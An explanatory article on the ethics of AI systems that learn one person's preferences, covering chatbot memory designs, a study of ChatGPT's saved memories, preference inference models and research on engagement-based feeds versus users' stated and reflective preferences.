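# The ethics of AI systems that learn one person's preferences over time

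## How does an AI system learn what one person prefers, and what does it store?

Recommender systems, AI assistants and chatbots increasingly adapt to individual users. A video service orders its home page by what a viewer has watched, and a chatbot suggests a dinner that suits the diet its user mentioned months earlier. Personalisation means changing a system's output to suit one user. It relies on a user profile, the stored or learned description of one person that a system uses to tailor its service to them.

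Writers disagree over whether keeping a profile of someone's preferences is a kind of surveillance, when tailoring becomes manipulation, and whether anyone can meaningfully consent to years of profiling. They also disagree over how profiling affects autonomy, a person's capacity to form, examine, revise and act on their own ends. Much of this depends on what the system stores and how it gets that information. A list of ten facts that a user typed in and can delete raises different worries from several hundred numbers that a company calculated from the same user's clicks.

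### Explicit and implicit signals

Explicit signals are what a user deliberately tells the system about their wishes, such as a star rating or an instruction to keep answers short. Implicit signals are what the system picks up from behaviour or conversation, such as a film a viewer abandoned after ten minutes or the draft a writer kept when offered two. Preference inference means working out a person's unstated preferences from what they say and do.

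Conversation blurs the line between stated and inferred preferences. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a personal preference and "I live near San Francisco" as an example of an implicit one. The remark about San Francisco expresses no wish, but the assistant is meant to infer from it that the user would welcome local suggestions.

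A designer can learn about a user by asking them, recording how they use one service, or watching them across many. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on inferring people's motives from their computer use, describes the trade-offs. Asking works well where a system would otherwise have to guess, but people often struggle to put their needs into words. Recording their use of a single service takes no effort from the user but covers only a small part of their life. Watching their whole screen covers more, but the paper identifies surveillance and persuasion as the clear risks.

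### From recommender systems to assistants with memory

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, songs or posts to show, were profiling users long before chatbots were. For decades they have used collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the records of users with similar histories. In a common version, the system gives each user a list of numbers and each item another list of the same length, then adjusts both until multiplying them together comes close to the ratings and clicks already on record. The user's list is their profile. Nobody can read it as a description, because no single number has to stand for a taste such as "likes westerns", but it predicts well enough to decide the order of items on a page.

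The language model underneath a chat assistant does not ordinarily change as one person talks to it, and it begins each conversation with only the text in its input. To keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, an assistant needs a function called memory. Software stores text about the user and adds some of it to the model's input next time. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a trial of the feature and gave the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. From the beginning, users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details unprompted.

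*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that recommenders and assistants need different profiles. TikTok, Instagram and Google can match advertisements to audiences using broad, stable interest categories. An assistant has to keep up a coherent exchange with one person over months, so it needs some grasp of that person's goals, plans and beliefs. Platforms also act as intermediaries between people who make content and people who consume it, whereas a chatbot takes part in the conversation and can use its profile of the person to frame a choice.

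An assistant's profile of a person can now combine what they tell it with records of what they search for and watch. Google lets some subscribers connect its Gemini assistant to their Gmail, photos, search records and YouTube history. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, lists files and connected apps among the sources memory can use.

### Forms of storage

The simplest method is to keep the user's past messages without summarizing them into a profile. With *long context*, the system puts as many of those messages as will fit into the model's input. Every reply then takes more computing, though *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (Lee, 2024) describes techniques that reduce the amount. Zhao and colleagues also note that language models given large volumes of unstructured material struggle to find meaningful patterns in it and fall back on generic or invented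 answers. A related method that takes less computing is to leave old chats in storage and search them when a question seems to need it. Anthropic's assistant Claude does this for paying users, according to the help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, current in November 2026.

*Saved facts* are short written entries, such as "User is vegetarian". ChatGPT's 2024 memory was a list of such entries. OpenAI now acknowledges that the system wrote entries only during a conversation, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and let entries go stale, so ChatGPT might still recommend dinner in Singapore after the trip. A major advantage of a list is that users can read it. Users can also read Claude's current memory, which saves individual topics as they chat and lets them open, change or delete each one.

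*Summaries of past chats* replace the list with a summary that the system keeps updating. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes back over a user's chat history and combines information from many conversations. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". An older version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still use, rewrites its summary every 24 hours. Summaries stay more current than lists and need no instruction from the user, but they are harder to inspect. OpenAI warns that the high-level memory summary ChatGPT shows may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

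*Structured profiles* store information about a person as separate claims or fields, often with links to the evidence for each. This lets a program or a person check one claim at a time and trace it to its source. The General User Model, a research system that Zhao and colleagues use as a comparison, watches a person's computer activity and produces statements about them, such as "he uses a particular timer website in his work routine." MemoryBank, an earlier design that Lee reviews, stores, recalls and updates memories using a method inspired by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve.

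A *reward model fitted to one user* is a reward function learned from that person's choices. A reward function scores outcomes by how well they satisfy someone's preferences, and a system is built to maximise that score. AI companies commonly fit one reward function to the pooled judgements of many people and use it to train a model for everybody. One person makes too few choices to train a large model from nothing, so the personal version often starts from the pooled one and learns a small correction. The fitted model contains no sentences and is as opaque as the recommender's list of numbers, but it has a precise meaning, and the mathematics behind it shows what any system can and cannot infer from behaviour.

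### From choices to a number

Suppose a person chooses between two options, A and B, whose rewards to them are $r_A$ and $r_B$. The usual model makes the probability of choosing A the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the rewards are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often as the gap grows.

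Fitting the model means running it backwards. If the person chooses A with frequency $p$, the gap that best explains the record is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, a meal assistant might offer its user a choice each evening between ordering delivery and cooking from a recipe. If the user picks delivery on eight of ten evenings, $p$ is 0.8, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ is 4, and the fitted gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, in favour of delivery. The assistant then predicts an 80% chance that the user will choose delivery, and if its builders designed it to maximise the user's reward, it will suggest delivery first.

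The figure of 1.39 is a difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards would change nothing, and the record does not show whether the user enjoys both dinners or neither. It also does not separate strength of preference from consistency of choice, since a mild liking that someone follows consistently can produce the same record as a strong liking that they follow erratically. Ten evenings is also a small sample, and a user with no preference would pick delivery eight or more times in about 5% of such stretches. If this user had picked delivery every time, the formula would return infinity, which is why practical systems pull their estimates towards zero or towards the estimate for the average user.

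Recording more evenings makes the estimate more precise. Eighty deliveries in a hundred evenings give the same gap of 1.39 with about a third of the statistical uncertainty. But more evenings won't show why the user chose as they did. The fitted gap is 1.39 whether they like delivery, came home tired, or tapped whatever was at the top of the screen. Someone who likes delivery would welcome more restaurants, while someone who is tired might prefer a ten-minute recipe. If the user just taps the top item, the list has to be reordered before anyone can learn anything about their tastes.

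A more detailed model can separate these causes only if the data vary in the right way. In such a model, the gap is $a + bt + cf$, where $a$ is taste, $t$ is how tired the user is, and $f$ is 1 when delivery is listed first and 0 when it is second. If the assistant always lists delivery first, $f$ never changes, and the record can determine $a + c$ but not $a$ or $c$ separately. Randomizing the order would separate them. Separating out tiredness requires measuring it, either by asking the user or by collecting more data about their day. Designers who want a less misleading profile will therefore often have reason to intrude further on the user's privacy.

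The logistic model describes only what the user did with the options on the screen. Those choices may not match the user's considered preference, which is what they would choose with adequate information, a good range of options and enough self-control. Assistants that store profiles as text don't use this model, but they can also mistake behavior for preference when they write "User prefers delivery on weeknights".

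### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The best available evidence on what such written profiles contain comes from Dash and colleagues, who examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's list of saved memories. Eighty people donated their data after requesting it from OpenAI under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The donors came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and at least 90 days of active use. Fifty-eight were men, 53 were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. Fifteen had no entries, so the 2,050 belong to the other 65. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, it did so at roughly one message in eleven.

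ChatGPT started 96% of the entries itself. The researchers found a user request behind only 84 of them, and only 25 donors had ever made one. They looked for requests by searching messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "forget". This search misses a user who writes "keep this in mind for next time" and wrongly counts one who asks how to store apples, so the true share could be slightly above or below 96%. But users could have started most of the entries only if the search missed some 900 requests, which is hard to believe.

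The researchers had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own language models, classify each entry using the relevant legal definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, and 7% as containing the specially protected kinds, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. Health was by far the most common of these, appearing in 61% of the specially protected entries. The shares were larger when counted by donor. Among donors with entries, 91% had some personal data on the list, 54% had some specially protected data, and 35% had some data about their health.

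OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. The 7% of the 2,050 entries labelled sensitive comes to about 140, more than all the requests that the keyword search found. Even if all those requests were about sensitive information, dozens of sensitive entries would remain that nobody seems to have asked for. However, the labels are rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time. Errors this frequent matter most in a rare category, so the 7% is the least certain figure in the study.

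Labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement between the model and the human checkers. By this count, 52% of entries recorded something about the user's mind. Nearly three quarters of these recorded desires, which the researchers define to include the preferences and goals that a memory for personalisation is meant to store. Emotions appeared in 14%. Some entries were intimate. One noted that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

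ChatGPT also seems to leave out some sensitive content when it selects what to store. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then ran them on all the donors' messages, including those from which ChatGPT had stored nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

The study's headline claim that 84% of entries were grounded in what users said is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, in which the researchers included earlier memory entries written by ChatGPT itself. The overlap with the one message that triggered the entry was 47%. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries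 were rated unsupported because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

Still, 9% of 2,050 is about 185 doubtful entries, or nearly three for each person who had any. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user might have been choosing a present for a nephew, so ChatGPT made a smaller version of the meal assistant's mistake.

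The study's 80 participants were heavy users by design, with at least 100 conversations each, and someone who opens ChatGPT once a month has probably given it less to save. The entries also come from the older saved list. OpenAI has since moved to the synthesised summary, which draws on far more of what a person has typed, though users with the option can switch back to the list. The study's percentages do not carry over to the summary. Finally, the tests of faithfulness compared entries with transcripts, and only the donors could judge whether they would have recognised themselves in the entries.

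### Inferring motives from behaviour

Zhao and colleagues did put that question to the people described. They complain that current assistants record what users do but ignore why. For example, a student who has ChatGPT finish her homework gets more help finishing homework, although she may have enrolled to learn the subject and just have too many deadlines.

Behavior latticing builds a profile of the user in layers. The tested version takes screenshots whenever the user types or clicks, and a model turns these into plain observations of what the person did, which form the bottom layer, $\mathcal{L}_0$. A second model then searches one day's observations for groups that recur or conflict. For each group, it writes an "insight", a guess at the motive, and stores it with the observations that support it. These insights form $\mathcal{L}_1$. Repeating this step on the insights from several days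 produces $\mathcal{L}_2$, which the system uses as its profile. The structure is called a lattice because one observation may support many insights or none. In one example, a researcher named Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The system infers that she wants to appear sophisticated but worries about seeming inaccessible.

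Nine people ran the software for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves. Half the statements came from the lattice and half from the General User Model, which stays closer to observed facts. They gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. For accuracy, the lattice's statements averaged 1.30 and the General User Model's averaged 1.72. For depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who the person is, the lattice's averaged 1.17 and the General User Model's averaged −0.37.

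The authors conclude that their method gains depth without losing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That is a generous reading of a study with nine participants. The motives did score lower, and a sample this small could easily miss a real loss. People's judgments of whether a character sketch fits them can also mislead. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people will accept a flattering or vague description as uniquely their own even when everyone in the room received the same one. This is less of a concern for the many statements in the lattice that are specific enough to be wrong. Rating statements written about another participant would have been a stronger control than rating a list of dry facts.

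The system made errors in describing participants. It treated one man's evenings of cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research, and he briefly wondered whether he had a problem before deciding that he did not. He accepted that cooking competed with his research but rejected the judgement that this was bad for him, which the system had presented as part of a factual description. Another participant ran the software over her spring break, and it described how she behaved on holiday. A third found some of the statements "dramatized".

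Inferred motives changed what an assistant offered. In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. For a user writing a report who tended to drift to social media when unsure of herself, the agent with access to her inferred motives suggested breaking the work into small pieces with planned breaks, while an agent given only the task suggested an outline. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the motive-guided actions higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84) and rated both kinds of action equally useful in the moment (4.87 each). The result is modest, but it is relevant to the tired user of the meal assistant, because an assistant with only that user's record of choices would have kept suggesting delivery.

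### Which assistants remember by default

Commercial assistants do not yet watch most people's screens in this way, but several keep a memory unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic's help page, memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* described memory as off for members of business accounts unless they turned it on. By November, it was on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October. Sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics have a separate switch, off by default. Claude does not save government identity numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request.

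Google also turns on Gemini's memory of past chats by default, as it stated for the UK in April 2026 (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*) and for Canada. The feature had begun to reach free users worldwide, except in Europe, that February (9to5Google, 2026). Users must choose separately to connect Gmail, photographs or search history, at least under the rules that Google published for American subscribers in early 2026. Once they do, personalisation is on in every new chat. In November Google began adding a page where users can read and correct what Gemini remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

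The evidence on ChatGPT's default settings is older and second-hand. OpenAI's help page explains how to turn memory on and off but doesn't give the default for ordinary accounts. In 2025 the technology sites BGR and Neowin reported that memory was on by default in most of the world, but that free users in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had to turn on the feature that draws on past chats. A British user who kept the defaults would therefore have started with memory of past chats off in free ChatGPT in 2025 and on in Gemini a year later.

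## Does what a person does show what they want?

An assistant that remembers by default gathers most of its evidence about a user without asking, and much of that evidence is a record of what the user did. To infer preferences from this record, a designer has to assume that people choose what they prefer. Economists call this the revealed-preference assumption. Under it, a shopper who buys tea when coffee costs no more prefers tea. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to describe consumers by their purchases alone because he wanted a theory of demand that didn't rely on guesses about their minds.

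Companies that run recommender systems often assume that people's choices show both what they prefer and what is good for them. Suppose a company ranks videos by how long a viewer will probably watch them and describes the result as what she wants. The company has inferred from her watching a video that she preferred it, and from that preference that more of the same would be good for her. Both inferences can fail. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and a click doesn't record what the person believed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice does not show that he preferred death to a life with her. People can also prefer things that are bad for them, such as staying up for one more episode before an early shift.

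### Revealed, stated and considered preference

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who propose building recommender systems on large language models, distinguish revealed preferences from considered ones. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they prefer among the options they noticed. A considered preference requires adequate information, good options and enough self-control. A stated preference, what a person says they prefer when asked, differs from both, but writers on recommender systems often use it as a stand-in for the considered one.

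What a person does, what they say they want, and what they would want under better conditions can all differ. Imagine a man who scrolls through celebrity gossip most nights but tells a survey that he would like more foreign news. If he had tried a month of each, and were less tired in the evenings, he might find that he preferred novels to both. A profile based on his clicks would be full of gossip, while one based on his survey answers would be full of foreign news. Neither would include novels, because the app does not offer them.

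Lazar and colleagues add that some preferences never show up in behaviour. A person may want calmer public debate, but they can't express that wish with any single click, and they may click on an outrageous post because it is there.

Watching a video can be a poor sign of approval. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on filtering out unwanted recommendations, uses logs from one video platform to examine videos that users watched once without complaint, saw again and then reported. On average, users watched these videos for longer the second time, perhaps because they were checking them before reporting. A system that learned from watch time would have treated the extra seconds as a sign that users liked the videos. Reports could correct the error, but more than 95% of users report fewer than 1% of the videos they watch.

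### What makes a preference a considered one

The definition from Lazar and colleagues leaves open how much information is adequate and how much self-control is enough. Philosophers and economists have tried to be more exact.

On the full-information account, which Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed in the 1970s and 1980s, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. In Railton's refined version, it depends on what this informed person would want their uninformed self to want. A fully informed traveller would have no use for a map, for example, but would want their lost self to want one. For a news feed, this means asking what a reader would pick for herself if she knew how every possible mix of news would affect her.

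David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that nobody could be in that position. To know what a life is like, a person has to live it, and some experiences rule out others. In Sobel's example, an Amish life is shaped partly by knowing little about the alternatives, so someone who has also lived the alternatives can no longer know it from the inside. The problem is milder for news feeds, since a reader can try two feeds for a month each. But a designer who cannot run that trial has to guess the result, and may guess that the reader would come to share the designer's tastes.

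An addict may want a drug and also wish that he did not want it. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt called such a wish a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. He argued that people act freely when they are moved by desires they want to be moved by. Designers may find this account attractive because they can simply ask users what they would like to want.

Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire. If an addict's craving is not his real will just because he has it, neither is his wish to be rid of the craving, and the same problem applies to a third-order desire. Frankfurt later answered that the regress stops when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. But people can be wholehearted about standards that a family or a church drilled into them. A gay man who wholeheartedly wishes he were straight is not obviously better off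 with a profile that gives that wish priority over his attractions.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 starting from a person's own preferences and removing the mistakes. In his view, people's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This overlaps with the full-information account, but it is closer to something an engineer could attempt, because the engineer can correct one error at a time. For instance, a system could ignore clicks made at two in the morning or adjust for people's tendency to tap whatever comes first.

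Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this kind of cleaning presupposes a rational agent inside each person, with a full set of preferences that faulty psychology hides. Psychologists have not found such an agent. Suppose a diner takes whichever comes first on the counter, fruit or cake. Correcting for position would recover his true preference only if he had one that did not depend on position, and he may not. The same may be true of the meal assistant's user who taps the top item. Randomising the list would show how much position matters to him, but there might be no other preference to discover.

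These objections are hardest to answer when the choice is a major one or the person has no settled view. Many everyday cases are easier. Someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and watched for two hours had a preference that her viewing record doesn't show, and we can recognize this without a theory of ideal rationality.

### A platform that wants to help

Critics often blame such evenings on advertising, since a company that sells attention has a motive to keep it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the problem would remain even if the company wanted to help. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

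In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one user. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Once the user is scrolling, each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If the item appeals, the user goes on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

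While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average. For each item, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Interest continues after each item with probability $q$, so the expected number of items of real interest is $1/(1-q)$. Once interest ends, the user gains nothing from further items but still gives up $W$ for each.

The expected number of these extra items is $p/(1-p)$, which depends on a detail of timing. The last item of real interest can itself trigger the impulse. With probability $1-p$ it does not, and the user leaves at once with no extra items. With probability $p$ the user sees one extra item, which may trigger the impulse again, and so on. Adding up $p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots$ gives $p/(1-p)$. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ of a visit are therefore

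$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose a user has a real interest in 10 items on average ($q = 0.9$). Each of these adds 2 to the value of a visit, and every item subtracts 1. With no impulse, a visit has a net value of 10. The table shows what happens as $p$ rises.

| Probability $p$ that impulse carries the user on | Expected items per visit | Expected net value of a visit |
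|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | +1 |
| 0.91 (exactly 10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

At a moreishness of 0.95, the reflective self expects a visit to leave it worse off and stays away, so the company would never observe the 29-item visit. If the company made its content steadily more moreish, it would see visits lengthen from 10 items to 20, interpret this as growing satisfaction, and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

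The company cannot tell from the length of a visit where it is in the table. A user with no impulse problem and a real interest in 19 items would also stay for 19, and would gain 19 from the visit instead of 1. Surveying people after each session helps, but the results can be hard to interpret. At $p = 0.5$, longer sessions would go with higher satisfaction, but at $p = 0.9$ the model predicts no relation, because on average half of the additional items in a longer session benefit the user and the other half do equal harm.

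Making content more moreish can benefit the user, because the items that are hardest to leave may also be the ones people most enjoy. If an item's value rose from 2 to 3 as $p$ went from 0 to 1, the user would do best at a $p$ of about 0.68, where the net value of a visit is 14.7. A company that maximised session length would raise $p$ to about 0.95, where the net value is zero.

Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part. A person learning to mend a tap might need ten clear videos worth 2 each, or fifteen padded ones worth 1.5 each. If the time spent on each video is worth 1, the padded videos keep the person watching longer but give a net value of 7.5 instead of 10.

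Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to tell which kind of content it has. It can insert a break into the feed, which gives the reflective self a chance to decide whether to stay. If many users leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. The company can also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visits. These tests rely on the model's assumption that the reflective self correctly foresees how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, and the company would see nothing wrong in the number of visits.

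The model shows how a well-meaning company could go wrong, but not how often this happens. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that unplanned use is what troubles people. For a week, the researchers followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates who used social media for at least an hour or two a day, and collected surveys on 1,445 sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. This fits the idea that the extra items cause the harm. However, participants estimated the gap themselves, and someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may wrongly remember having planned only ten minutes.

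### What Twitter ranked and what its users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets Twitter selected for users with those users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working website. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, which were presented in random order. The study examined the ranking's selections on one occasion and did not change anyone's feed, so it cannot show what months of using the engagement-based feed would do.

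The engagement ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to a political out-group than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. These are modest shifts. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 59% of the ranked tweets would be more partisan than the average tweet in the newest-first feed. The shift in expressed anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations. Participants also felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

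For each tweet, the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Over the whole feed, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets alone, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so for politics, users' behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences. The whole-feed result is quoted less often but matters just as much, because it suggests that users, by their own account, were served no worse by a system that learned from their behaviour than by one that didn't.

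Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The tweets in this feed also left users feeling much the same about both sides as the engagement feed did. The pool had only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

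### How young adults explain the gap

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young American adults about why they engage with posts they do not value. To find these participants, the researchers gave people one minute to react to eight news posts as they would on social media. Each person then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers identified a gap between stated and revealed preferences when someone reacted to low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin.

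The researchers deliberately left out the four people who showed no gap, so the study does not measure how common such gaps are. Another 34 people did show one, but even that ratio would be a poor estimate, because the researchers had told people to react instinctively against a visible timer, which is likely to produce reactions they would not stand by.

The interviews are more useful for showing how people understand the difference. One participant had liked a conspiracy post once and then received many similar posts. Each interviewee also arranged posts from a set of fifteen for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Most favoured trustworthy sources and a range of views, and on average their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. Kim and colleagues had participants choose for somebody else to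 discourage them from making themselves look good, so the feeds reflect what people think others should see more than what they would enjoy themselves.

Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they approached the task as a social media company would. The other two said they wanted educational, trustworthy news but did not know which outlets were reliable, and picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake. Participants also misjudged the engagement feed, describing it as one-sided although its mix of left-leaning and right-leaning sources was about as balanced as that of their own feeds.

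### Where the gap is small

Some behaviour fairly closely matches what people say about themselves. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about basic values such as caring, tradition and security. A language model rated which values the posts in their feeds expressed. For each person, the researchers correlated the ranking of values from the survey with the ranking from the feed, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

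People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The results for other behaviour and for the posts that X's algorithm promoted differed by party.

| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
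| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts are revealed preferences too, and here they are a reasonable guide to what people want, but replies are not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code the company published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from users' arguments and then shows them more posts to argue with. They have not tested this explanation, and they have little data on replies. The participants whose engagement they could analyse made 961 likes, reposts and replies. If 6.8% of these were replies, as the paper's overall figure suggests, there were only about 65.

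The study also assumes that a good feed would reflect its user's values, which is open to doubt. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which describes a method for ranking posts by values, concedes that what people want to see may differ from what they value. For example, someone who cares deeply about helping others may open X to check the football scores.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of how many people have a gap that would change what a system shows them. The researchers trained two recommenders on answers from 898 people, one to predict which article a person "actually" wanted to read and the other to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. They chose the ten articles the recommenders could pick from partly because people's answers to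 the two questions differed most for those articles. Even so, both recommenders would have picked the same article for about half of the 898.

In the main experiment, 2,504 of the 6,488 new participants received an article from one of the two recommenders and would have received a different one from the other. Of those given an article picked for their actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those given one picked for their ideal preferences. Everyone then read the article they had been given. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52) but felt the "ideal" ones left them better off (3.91 against 3.20). They would also pay more for the ideal service, $2.19 a month against $1.84.

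Both recommenders learned from what people said. People state a preference when they answer "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?", just as they do when they answer the ideal question. They can evidently hold two conflicting preferences, know about both and report them, so a designer can ask about the conflict instead of inferring it from behaviour.

### Does the reflective self have the better claim?

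In the two-selves example, +1 and −9 measure how much a visit is worth to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat that self's preferences as the user's "actual" ones, but they assume this without arguing for it. If value were measured by the impulsive self's preferences instead, the extra items would count as gains.

The results from Khambatta and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure could say the more enjoyable article served its reader better. The researchers favor the ideal article because people felt better off after reading it, but some of that feeling may be satisfaction at having read something respectable.

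Reflection can also go badly wrong. Philosophers since Jonathan Bennett in the 1970s have discussed Huckleberry Finn, who concludes after careful thought that he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, but finds he can't. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to good reasons that he misses when he deliberates. In a more ordinary case, a father plans to answer email all evening but gets drawn into a game with his daughter. A system that always gave priority to plans would record the game as a lapse. The research system that described a man's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his work made this kind of mistake.

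Recent psychology also casts doubt on the idea of two selves. Ahmed and colleagues favour an account of self-control as a single calculation that weighs the expected reward, the effort and the value of what the person gives up. On that account, there is one person who weighs things differently at eight in the morning and at eleven at night, with no separate reflective self to consult. Kleinberg and colleagues can accept this, because they use the two selves as a convenient way to describe inconsistent choices, not as a theory of the mind. But they then need a reason to prefer the morning's weighting.

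There are some reasons to prefer what a person wants on reflection. A person making plans can take the pleasure of scrolling into account, whereas a person in the middle of scrolling seldom thinks about tomorrow. People also act on their plans by setting timers, deleting apps or paying for software that blocks them, and hardly anyone pays for software to make them scroll more. These points favour reflection only because it usually takes in more of what the person cares about. When it takes in less, as with Huck, it loses this advantage. Even where the reflective preference is the better guide, that does not by itself entitle an assistant to refuse a request for the user's own good.

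The preferences people report in surveys may not be reflective ones. People tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, or answer without much thought, and small changes in a question can greatly affect the answers. In the Twitter study, users said which tweets they wanted to see and ended up with fewer from political opponents. Kim and colleagues' interviewees decided what a fictional person's feed should contain, and most made a point of including both sides. The two groups differed in other ways, but both sets of answers count as stated preferences, and a company could not satisfy both.

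Longer questioning seems to help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared a feed based on an interview about their preferences with one based on their own written description. They preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the description feed 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. When a structured form replaced the interview, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

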